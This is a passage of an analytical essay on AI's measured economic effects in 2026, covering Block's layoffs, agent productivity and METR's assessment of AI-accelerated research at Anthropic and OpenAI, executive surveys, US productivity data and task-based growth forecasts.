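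The wage savings could explain the rest. Block bought back shares in the first half of 2026 at an average of about $60. It has about 600 million shares, so the company was worth very roughly $36 billion, and a 20% rise would be about $7 billion. If each of the 4,000 jobs cost Block $250,000 a year, which is a guess, the layoffs save $1 billion a year, and $7 billion is an ordinary valuation for a lasting saving of that size. Investors only had to believe that Block could keep its revenue with fewer people.

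An executive who expects a similar response has a reason to present any cut as a bet on AI. It is hard to establish how often this happens. Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that AI was the top reason employers gave for US layoffs in March 2026, but the firm counts stated reasons, so its figure rises when companies relabel cuts they would have made anyway. Employers attributed about 27,600 job cuts to AI in the first quarter, so Block's 4,000 could make up about a seventh of the count.

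In the best-known cases, there is nearly always a documented reason for the job cuts other than AI. Coinbase was in a crypto slump, Salesforce's sales were growing slowly, and Amazon and Meta needed money for data centres. Block was already shrinking. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that it had been restructuring since 2024, with repeated job cuts, as its share price lagged. Less than three weeks before Block announced the 40% cut, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the staff might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. These companies attracted scrutiny because they were prominent, so they can't show how often employers in general have another reason for cutting jobs.

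Chen and Stratton found that firms that adopted AI did not measurably reduce their total staff, which is better evidence about the typical company than Block's cut. If agents had commonly let companies do without a tenth of their staff, let alone 40%, by March 2026, the study would have shown it. Either few adopters made large cuts because of AI, or other adopters hired enough people to offset them.

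Companies can also hide AI's role. Fortune observed that some technology executives avoid admitting that their job cuts are related to AI, and Salesforce did not mention AI in its official layoff notices. A survey that relied on employers' explanations would therefore overstate AI's role in some cases and understate it in others, though the share-price gains give executives more reason to exaggerate it than to hide it.

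### What to expect in 2027

Block forecasts gross profit of $14.52 billion for 2027, 15% more than in 2026, and adjusted operating income of $4.58 billion, 30% more. If it meets the gross profit forecast with 6,000 staff, gross profit per employee will be $2.42 million, also up 15%. That figure can't nearly double again, as it did in 2026, without another large layoff, so 2027 will be a much better test of what the remaining staff and their agents can do.

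If the gains from AI are large, Block should be able to launch products faster with the same staff, and growth outside lending should continue to speed up. Dorsey said in August that this was already happening. Block also reported that agents had helped to write and review nearly all of its code changes in June, but that measures use of the tools rather than productivity. *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026* (Faye, 2026) describes Builderlab, a set of agent tools that Block developed for itself and began selling in November. Block expects its first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter. Sales will be a more interesting sign, because they would show that other companies find the tools worth buying, but they also give Dorsey a commercial reason to advertise Block's reorganisation as a success.

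Over-hiring, which Dorsey partly admitted, could account for much of the cut. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 staff had little useful work to do. The remaining 6,000 could then replace the other 8,000 if each did 33% more work. That is less than the 40% gain in code that Block claimed, although engineers would have to turn the extra code into a similar gain in finished work, and everyone else would have to keep up with them. If over-hiring does explain much of the cut, the savings will last, but output per person will grow at an ordinary pace from 2027, and companies that copy Block without surplus staff will be disappointed.

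If lending is the main cause of Block's gross profit growth, that growth will keep slowing as the loan book matures. Block's forecast of 15% growth is consistent with that. A recession would make it obvious whether lending is the main cause, because loan losses would rise while new lending shrank. Block expects its loan losses to grow more slowly, and gross profit minus those losses is the figure to watch.

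These three explanations are compatible, but the results so far fit lending and over-hiring better than a sudden gain from AI. Lending explains why growth sped up before the cut and slowed after it, and over-hiring explains why Block could cut 40% of its staff without missing a forecast.

The remaining possibility is that Block has stopped doing work that isn't missed right away, such as maintaining old systems, checking for fraud and keeping up with financial regulation. Factories that cut jobs in the 1980s often became less productive for a while, and Meta's staff spent 70% more time on major failures this year. At Block, neglect would appear in 2027 as service failures, departing customers, more spending on contractors, rehiring or fines. Adjusted operating income leaves out legal charges, so Block could meet its 30% target for 2027 even if its cuts had caused an expensive compliance failure.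 Ordinary operating income is therefore a better measure for detecting neglected work.

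## Agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Block's lending and its earlier over-hiring make it hard to see what agents contributed there. Agents should help more at the companies that build them. Staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use the newest models, including some that have not been released. Few people have more practice with them. Much of their research is writing code and running experiments, and a computer can often check whether an experiment worked. A better training method is also sure to be used, because it goes straight into the company's next model, while a new phone app has to compete for people's time.

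Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of their agents' work in 2026, and Anthropic let outsiders examine its internal data. If agents had not sped up research at these two companies, other companies' claims of productivity gains would be very hard to believe.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated how often agents finished the work researchers handed them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model), but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users.

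OpenAI had described how it judged success in a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It sorted tasks by how long a person would probably need and used an AI classifier to decide whether the agent had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, leaving out those where the classifier was uncertain. This could overstate the agents' success rate, since they tend to do best on tasks with a checkable outcome. The rate also rises if researchers delegate only the tasks they expect an agent to finish. But this year they have also been delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which lowers it. If the same is true of the November estimates, the rise since March is more trustworthy than the 46% figure.

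A 46% success rate saves less than 46% of researchers' time, because they also have to describe and check the tasks they delegate. Suppose researchers delegate 100 three-hour tasks, spend half an hour describing and checking each one, and do the failures themselves. At March's 23% success rate, they would spend 50 hours on delegation and 231 hours on the 77 failures. The total would be 281 hours instead of 300, raising their output per hour by about 7%. At October's 46% rate, they would spend 212 hours, and output per hour would rise by about 42%. The gain grows about sixfold when the success rate doubles, because the 50 hours spent on delegation offset most of the time saved in March.

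The example covers only work that researchers delegate. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents produced. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottlenecks.

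METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot experiment that randomly assigned participants to Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, so nobody could hold back unsuitable tasks, as developers did in METR's earlier trials. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This suggests that better models, and not just practice, are making developers faster. But the experiment used only one task, with the kind of clear numerical target that suits agents, and no group worked without AI.

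### The pace of model improvement at Anthropic

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and this speeds up its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster as a result. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but let METR use its models for free.

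METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the scores, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the estimate might have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

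Outsiders cannot easily check the result because it depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, was not the explanation. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions also cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speed-up. Cotra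 works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

There are still good reasons to believe the main finding. METR's researchers had not expected such a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they were unlikely to be looking for one. Anthropic had also claimed less in public than METR found, saying in an August document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A company that wanted to impress customers would have rounded up. But Anthropic had a reason to be cautious, because its safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold.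 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

### Faster progress and output per hour

A company that improves its models twice as fast has not necessarily doubled its labour productivity. Nobody knows what an extra point on the index is worth to customers, and the index rises partly because Anthropic uses more people and computing power. If Anthropic had 50% more researchers than in the earlier period, for example, progress per researcher would have risen by only a third (2/1.5 ≈ 1.33).

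Cotra calculates how much AI must have sped up the researchers. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to account for 5 of the 10 points gained in a year. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must account for 15 points for the yearly gain to double to 20, so researchers must make progress three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

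Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally and multiply together, so progress on methods grows with the square root of labour. A company would then need four to nine times as much effective labour to make progress two to three times as fast with no extra computing power for experiments. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra estimates that the company would need perhaps ten times as much today, but calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

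Even if researchers do work ten times faster, the models improve only twice as fast, because the rest of the gain goes into overcoming limited computing power and harder problems. So a researcher at Anthropic could truthfully report a tenfold speed-up when the company's progress per researcher had less than doubled.

The conversion from researcher productivity to overall research speed also depends heavily on the model used to calculate it. In a July note, METR (2026) included a guess that overall research would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. The staff reports do not settle the matter. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic employee survey and found the answers of little use as evidence because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed.

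Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also use computing power to run experiments. If agents triple what researchers can do, a sensible company will triple its computing power for experiments too, or many of the new ideas will go untested. In Tadepalli's calculation,

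progress = labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If labour and computing power both triple, progress triples, and labour accounts for 55% of the rise. If the same split applies to METR's 80%, AI's help accounts for about 44% of the acceleration (0.55 × 80%) and computing power for 36%.

Tadepalli infers the growth in computing power from Anthropic's incentives, so this estimate also relies on the argument from behaviour. Chips are expensive, and Anthropic may have added far fewer than the calculation assumes, in which case more of the gain is due to AI. Separating the two contributions matters because total factor productivity excludes the chips' share. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company acknowledged that its computing power had also grown significantly.

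OpenAI's experience that month suggests that computing power does hold back research. When the company restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity for work on other models, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

Counts of code are weaker evidence than the index or the task success rates. METR's July note gives several reasons why Anthropic's code output could overstate its real gains. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function, and some researchers may enjoy producing code that their work doesn't need. Much of the extra code may also be minor and worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code. If a researcher writes four times as much code, but each extra line is worth 10% as much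 as a normal one, the total value rises by 30%.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues for taking large increases in code more seriously. Suppose researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that work. Then even instant coding could at most double their code output, because the other work would fill all their time. If code output more than doubles, either agents have also sped up the other work or much of the new code is worth little. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about which assumptions are right.

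### Spending and staff

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $576,000 over 240 working days, according to its November report. The daily figure was four times the $600 that OpenAI reported for mid-August. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. The business-software company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code in April, less than a fiftieth of what OpenAI's median researcher used.

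List prices overstate what the AI costs OpenAI to run, though OpenAI could have sold some of that computing power to customers. At list prices, a company that pays a researcher $1 million a year would need 58% more output to cover the AI, and one that pays an engineer $200,000 would need almost four times the output. Few employers would use that much AI unless its price fell a long way, and a gain that depends on such heavy use is weak evidence of what an ordinary company will get for a few hundred dollars a month.

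Agents have not obviously replaced researchers. In mid-August OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, but this measures running time, not useful work. OpenAI gave no staff numbers in its September report and wrote that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Cotra, an outsider, assumes that Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate. If so, Anthropic kept hiring as its agents improved, while Meta, Block and Coinbase were cutting staff because of theirs.

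At OpenAI, agents have also taken over some of people's work without any reported layoffs. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers asked agents instead, and one team stopped its sessions to spend the time improving other systems. That team changed its work after seeing demand fall, whereas Meta's executives planned their cuts before they had much evidence of what agents could do.

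Continued hiring doesn't prove that agents can't replace staff. Companies competing to build the best model can use almost any amount of extra research, so they have reason to keep their researchers and do more of it. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Companies growing that fast would probably hire with or without agents, just as Coinbase might have cut jobs during a slump even without them.

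### What carries over to other companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents, so they have a commercial interest in showing that agents work. That is a good reason to discount OpenAI's figures, which come from its own classifier and staff. It is a weaker objection to METR's assessment, because METR saw internal data, took no payment and published the range of its estimates. Model progress is also harder to inflate than the number of pull requests, although a company can tune its models to tests. The combined evidence makes a large speed-up in AI research likely, but its exact size is quite uncertain.

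AI companies' early access to better models is a temporary advantage, because other companies will get those models when they are released. But they can't acquire the kind of work that AI researchers do. A bank that wants to change its lending software has to test it against decades-old systems, satisfy regulators and move its customers across. Agents speed up little of that work, which is consistent with Chen and Stratton finding no measurable gain in finished work at the firms they studied.

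The same contrast may exist inside Anthropic. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop AI research there from accelerating further over the next year. Yet in June, checking and reviewing code were still slowing Fiona Fung's team, which builds Claude Code. Anthropic's product engineers have the company's models and plenty of practice using them, and their work is much more like an ordinary software company's than model training is.

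## Executive surveys and national productivity statistics

Few companies are as well placed to use agents as Anthropic and OpenAI. In economy-wide surveys, most executives report that their firms use AI but that it has not yet affected productivity. US productivity has nevertheless grown faster since 2019 than in the previous 12 years, and economists disagree about how much AI has contributed.

### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

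In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The US and UK surveys, which the central banks backed, recruited executives by telephone and did not pay them. This matters because impostors can make up as many as 80% of the respondents to a paid online survey of executives.

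They found that 69% of firms used AI, most often to generate text. Yet 89% of executives saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw none on employment. If only 11% of firms noticed an effect on productivity, then at least 58% of all firms (69 − 11) used AI without noticing one, which is more than four in five of the firms that used it.

So a firm's use of AI is very weak evidence that its productivity has risen. But the figure covers any use of AI, and most of these firms had probably not reorganised around it. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

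The executives were more hopeful about the next three years and expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.3%. These averages are approximate, because executives chose from five broad answers instead of giving a number. Yotzov and colleagues counted any effect smaller than 5% as 2.5% and any larger one as 7.5%. For the next three years, 25% of executives expected a small gain and 12% a large one, which gives about 1.5% (0.25 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 7.5). The few who expected a loss bring the average down to 1.4%.

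By the same method, the average gain over the past three years was 0.29%. This could be too low. The method counts a firm that doubled its output the same as one that gained 6%. If firms with 1% of all workers had gained 50%, they would add 0.5 percentage points to the true average but less than 0.1 to the survey's. Executives who answered "no effect" may also have missed a small gain, since a gain of 0.5% in a company of 100 people is half of one person's work. If every firm in that group had gained 0.5%, the average would be about 0.7%. The surveys also leave out companies too new to be in the sample, some of which may have built themselves around AI from the start. But these corrections would leave the average at around 1%, far below the gains that Salesforce and Coinbase describe.

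### What executives can know

Executives can see their sales and headcount, but they have to guess what both would have been without AI. Yotzov and colleagues defend the executives' judgement by pointing to their forecasting record. Executives in the same panels have predicted their firms' sales and employment a year ahead since the 2010s, and their predictions correlate with the results but are too extreme. In one set of about 36,000 sales forecasts, firms that expected to grow 10 percentage points faster than others grew only about 5 points faster. Forecasting next year's sales is also familiar work, and no executive has a record of forecasting what AI will do over three years.

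Employees disagree with executives about AI's effects. Yotzov and colleagues asked about 3,000 US workers the same questions they had asked executives. The workers expected AI to raise productivity by only 0.9% over three years and employment at their firms by 0.5%, while US executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2%. Executives have better information about jobs because they decide how many people to hire.

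A newer survey allows an early check on one of the forecasts. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 5 November, includes new answers from the UK panel. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) reports that firms now put AI's effect at about 0.5% over the past three years, up from below 0.3% in the earlier survey. That is a rise of about 0.2 points in less than a year. UK executives had expected 1.9% over three years, or about 0.6 points a year, so the reported gain is below the forecast pace unless most of the gain comes later. The Bank found evidence of only a modest AI-driven rise in UK productivity growth, of 0.1 to 0.2 points a year since early 2024.

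Yotzov and colleagues report that 18% of businesses used AI in December 2025 according to the US Census Bureau's survey, compared with 78% in their own US survey a month earlier. They attribute such differences to question wording and the mix of firms, and their own figure gives large employers more weight. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve economists completed mostly in June, concluded that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

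### Reported and implied gains at 750 US firms

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 US finance chiefs how much AI had changed output per worker in 2025. The average answer was a rise of 1.8%. The researchers also asked how much AI had changed the company's revenue and its number of employees. Subtracting the second change from the first gives the implied gain in revenue per employee, which averaged only 0.6%. For 2026, the executives expected AI to raise output per worker by 3.0%, while their answers about revenue and staff implied a gain of 1.8%.

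Baslandze and colleagues describe the difference between the two figures as a gap between perceived and measured productivity. But the smaller figure also comes from the same executives' opinions, about what AI did to revenue and staff, rather than from company accounts. It is probably still the better estimate, because finance chiefs follow revenue closely, while "output per worker" can mean many different things in an office.

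The researchers think the gap is mostly a delay. Better work in 2025 should bring in revenue in 2026, and the gain reported for 2025 is about the same as the gain implied for 2026, though that match relies on the executives' own forecast. It is at least as likely that many of the gains never reach revenue. If AI helps a finance department finish its monthly report in two days instead of four, the finance chief will reasonably report higher output per worker, but the company's revenue per employee stays the same unless the department shrinks or uses the two days for something customers pay for.

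The wording of the question also explains why the two surveys seem to disagree. Yotzov and colleagues found that 91% of US executives saw no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. In the other survey, conducted in the same months, at least a quarter of finance chiefs reported that AI had raised output per worker, but at least three quarters of all the finance chiefs gave answers that implied no gain in revenue per employee. Measured by sales per employee, both surveys show no gain yet at most companies.

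Baslandze and colleagues attributed about 15% of the implied gain to more capital per worker and the rest to a revenue-based version of total factor productivity. This measure overstates AI's contribution, because most companies pay for AI by subscription and the calculation does not deduct the fees. The omission is small for a typical company, since the median company expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, less than 0.1% of the median revenue of $46 million.

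The gains were largest in finance and other highly skilled services, and were more closely associated with developing new products and serving customers better than with cutting costs. The method partly explains this pattern, since new products raise revenue. But the pattern is still a reason to doubt that layoffs are good evidence of AI's benefits.

### Hiring and reorganisation at Anthropic's customers

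Surveys with fixed answers can't show what companies did to get a gain. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Anthropic's models. The companies ranged from AI start-ups to law firms, trucking companies and century-old manufacturers.

*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described cutting a job that someone held. Most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) reports that nine companies had cut back on outsourced work such as software development and customer service. Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs.

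These companies are unlike Block and Meta, which cut thousands of jobs at once. They are more like the companies in the UK survey, where executives who expected AI to reduce employment thought about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. The best-known reorganisations of 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what most companies do with AI.

The interviewees said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising work. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes companies that let one person handle a whole process, much as Hammer recommended in 1990. Other companies moved staff to bottlenecks such as code review and sales decisions.

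This agrees with the research on computers in the 1990s, but it is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. All of them were its customers, so a company that reorganised around Claude, gained nothing and cancelled its subscription would not have been interviewed. Anthropic also benefits from the conclusion, because it implies that customers who see no benefit should blame how they are organised rather than the product.

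One interview shows how executives and statisticians can both miss a real productivity gain. An executive discovered that employees were hiding that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. If those employees had a 40-hour week, they were doing the same work in 30 hours, so their output per hour worked had risen by a third. But the company's output had not changed, and its records would still show 40 hours. Heavy AI users also created work for other people. One employee sent the IT department seven pages of AI-generated instructions, which took seconds to produce and much longer to decipher.

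### US productivity in late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of third-quarter labour productivity growth on 8 December 2026, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The table compares the original and revised estimates. The original figure for growth over the year comes from the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

| Change in output per hour | First estimate | Revised estimate |
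|---|---|---|
| Business outside farming, third quarter, annual rate | +3.6% | +4.9% |
| Business outside farming, compared with a year earlier | +2.1% | +2.4% |
| Manufacturing, third quarter, annual rate | +0.3% | −0.5% |

The revised 4.9% is the highest figure since the third quarter of 2020, but economists can learn very little about AI from it. It is an annual rate, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Output per hour rose by 1.2% during the quarter, revised from a first estimate of 0.9%. That revision of 0.3 percentage points is as large as the whole gain that the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues attributed to AI over three years, and it came almost entirely from new data on total output.

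Growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter, so the choice of quarter can change the conclusion. It was 2.1% in the second quarter, and the full-year figure implies that it averaged only about 1.3% in the two quarters before that.

Averages over whole business cycles are more reliable. Output per hour grew 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. The faster growth has made output per hour about 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. The recent growth rate is an improvement on a weak period, but it is only about the same as the average since 1947, which is 2.2%. During the computer boom, productivity grew more than 3% a year.

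### Competing explanations

The executives' answers suggest that AI accounts for little of the improvement. US executives put its contribution at less than 0.3% over the three years to the end of 2025, or about 0.1 of the extra 0.8 points a year. The finance chiefs' figure of 0.6% for 2025 would explain much more, but only for that year. Their forecast of 1.8 points for 2026 is hard to believe. If AI were already adding that much, everything else would have contributed only about 0.6 points to the past year's growth, well under half the rate before the pandemic.

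The timing of the improvement also counts against AI as its main cause. Carollo and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on national productivity had been small, and that the improvement probably reflected changes that came before generative AI spread. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects.

Investment in AI could raise productivity even if nobody used AI well. When a company builds a data centre, the construction and equipment count as output. Once the data centre opens, it earns a lot of revenue with few staff, so it raises output per hour as extra machinery does. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent productivity improvement to higher investment and heavier use of existing equipment and staff. This is consistent with the small role of capital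 in the finance chiefs' answers, because a few technology companies own the data centres and other companies rent them.

Heavier use of staff is closely related to weak hiring. In the third quarter, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while total hours did not change. Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters that employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month, and suggested that higher productivity could explain the slow hiring. Slow hiring could equally explain the higher productivity. A restaurant that has lost two waiters and puts off replacing them will serve more customers per hour worked, but the remaining staff can't keep up that pace for ever.

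Hiring fewer beginners also raises average output per worker without making anyone better at their job. In a hypothetical firm, 90 experienced staff each produce 100 units a year and ten trainees each produce 50, for an average of 95. If the firm stops taking trainees, the average rises to 100, a gain of about 5%. Some of that gain would reverse later, when the firm ran short of experienced people. The Bureau's measure of total factor productivity adjusts for changes in workers' experience, but output per hour does not.

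The pandemic's role is harder to assess. The Bureau measures growth from the end of 2019, before the slump began, so a rebound would only return productivity to its old path. To explain the faster growth, the pandemic would have to have changed something permanently. One possibility is the rate at which Americans start companies, which Yotzov and colleagues point out has been much higher since 2021. Younger firms are also more likely to use AI, so this explanation may overlap with AI use.

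Comparing industries is the best way to separate these causes, as Stiroh did for computers. If using AI raises productivity, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than the whole economy's. Manufacturing has hardly contributed, with output per hour growing only 0.3% a year since 2019. Finance chiefs in manufacturing and construction also reported some of the smallest gains from AI.

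The information sector's result is the best sign of AI in the national figures, but it has the same weakness as the early evidence on computers, much of which came from the industries that made them. The sector includes software companies, which use coding agents heavily, and companies that sell AI. Carollo and colleagues found that the companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Sales by these companies could raise the sector's productivity even if their customers gained nothing. Heaton reports that in the UK, which has no AI developers of comparable size, the sector best placed to benefit has not shown a marked rise in productivity.

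Financial results outside the technology sector are also discouraging. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) reports an analysis by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, which found that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at the large American companies in the S&P 500, excluding the seven biggest technology firms. Lower prices could be hiding some gains, but only if most of these companies were cutting prices at the same time. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, told Peck that almost every company has staff who report gains that never appear in its results. Banks, law firms and insurers buy AI but don't sell it, so faster growth in their output per hour would be much better evidence that AI raises productivity than further growth in the information sector.

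## What the record implies for AI economic forecasts

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ enormously. Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), the notes to a talk by the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, reports that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects about 0.5% of extra growth in total over a decade, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, projects growth of 10 to 20% a year. Much of the disagreement among economists comes from putting different numbers into the same formula. The experience of companies that have adopted agents helps economists judge some of those numbers.

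### From task savings to national productivity

The formula treats the economy as a list of tasks. When AI cuts the cost of a task by some fraction, the economy saves that fraction of its spending on the task. Suppose companies spend 1% of GDP on reviewing contracts and AI cuts the cost by 30%. They can review the same contracts and free up people and equipment worth 0.3% of GDP for other work, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.3%. Adding up the savings on every task gives the national gain. This result, known as Hulten's theorem, is accurate for small changes in an economy whose markets work reasonably well.

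In 2024 Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his inputs. Tasks that AI could affect made up 20% of GDP, and companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy (0.20 × 0.23). AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 27%. Labour accounted for 53.5% of their total cost, so the total cost would fall by 14.4% (0.27 × 0.535). Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

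Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got 6.8%, about ten times as much. They put the affected tasks at 60% of GDP, the profitable share at 50%, the saving at 40% and labour's share at 57%. Each is at most about three times Acemoglu's figure, but the differences multiply. The evidence for all of the inputs was thin at the time. Acemoglu's 23%, for example, came from research on computer vision, which had little to do with language models.

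### The formula with 2026 inputs

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to newer evidence in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's in-house research institute. Using data on how people use Claude, they estimate that AI had a significant role in 14% of the economy's tasks by mid-2026. But workers used it for only about one in ten instances of those tasks, so AI took part in roughly 1.4% of the economy's work. Evidence from field trials and leading firms suggests that AI cuts the cost of a task by 26 to 36%.

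Acemoglu's 27% is within that range, so the newer evidence gives little reason to change it. The share of the economy's work that AI will do is far less certain. Korinek and colleagues therefore describe three scenarios for 2030, without assigning probabilities to them.

| Inputs | Share of work done with AI | Cut in cost per task | Labour's share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings for mid-2026 | 1.4% | 30% | 60% | 0.3% so far |
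| Acemoglu (2024) | 4.6% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% by 2030 |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 30% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% by 2030 |

Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, in which a 36% cut counts as 0.45, so their rows do not multiply out exactly.

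Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate becomes 0.9% if the cost saving rises from 27% to 36%, and 1.7% if the share of work done with AI rises from 4.6% to 12%. With both changes it becomes 2.3%. The change in share has the larger effect, but the 12% is an assumption about 2030, and companies would have to use AI for more than eight times as much work as in mid-2026 to reach it.

The mid-2026 readings imply a TFP gain of about 0.3% so far. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported almost exactly the same gain in labour productivity for the three years to the end of 2025. The match may be partly luck, because the two measures differ. Still, both figures are small, even though one comes from data on AI use and the other from a survey.

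Measurements of coding agents show how easily a forecaster could exaggerate the saving per task. Demirer and colleagues report 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. If developers' time is the only cost, the cost of a commit has fallen by 64% (1 − 1/2.8) and the cost of a release by 23% (1 − 1/1.3). In the substantial scenario, the saving per commit would give a TFP gain of about 7%, and the saving per release about 2%. An earlier estimate based on people's conversations with Claude implied that AI makes tasks about five times faster, which would give a gain of more than 11%. Korinek and colleagues used only about a quarter of that estimate (in logarithms), which seems wise given how much of the extra code never reached users.

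Some forecasters quote TFP and others GDP, which makes their disagreements look larger than they are. In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by 3.1% and GDP by 8.3%. GDP rises more because AI shifts work from people to machines, companies buy more machines, and the workers who lose their jobs mostly find other work. Acemoglu's GDP forecast is also two or three times his TFP forecast.

### Acemoglu's latest estimate

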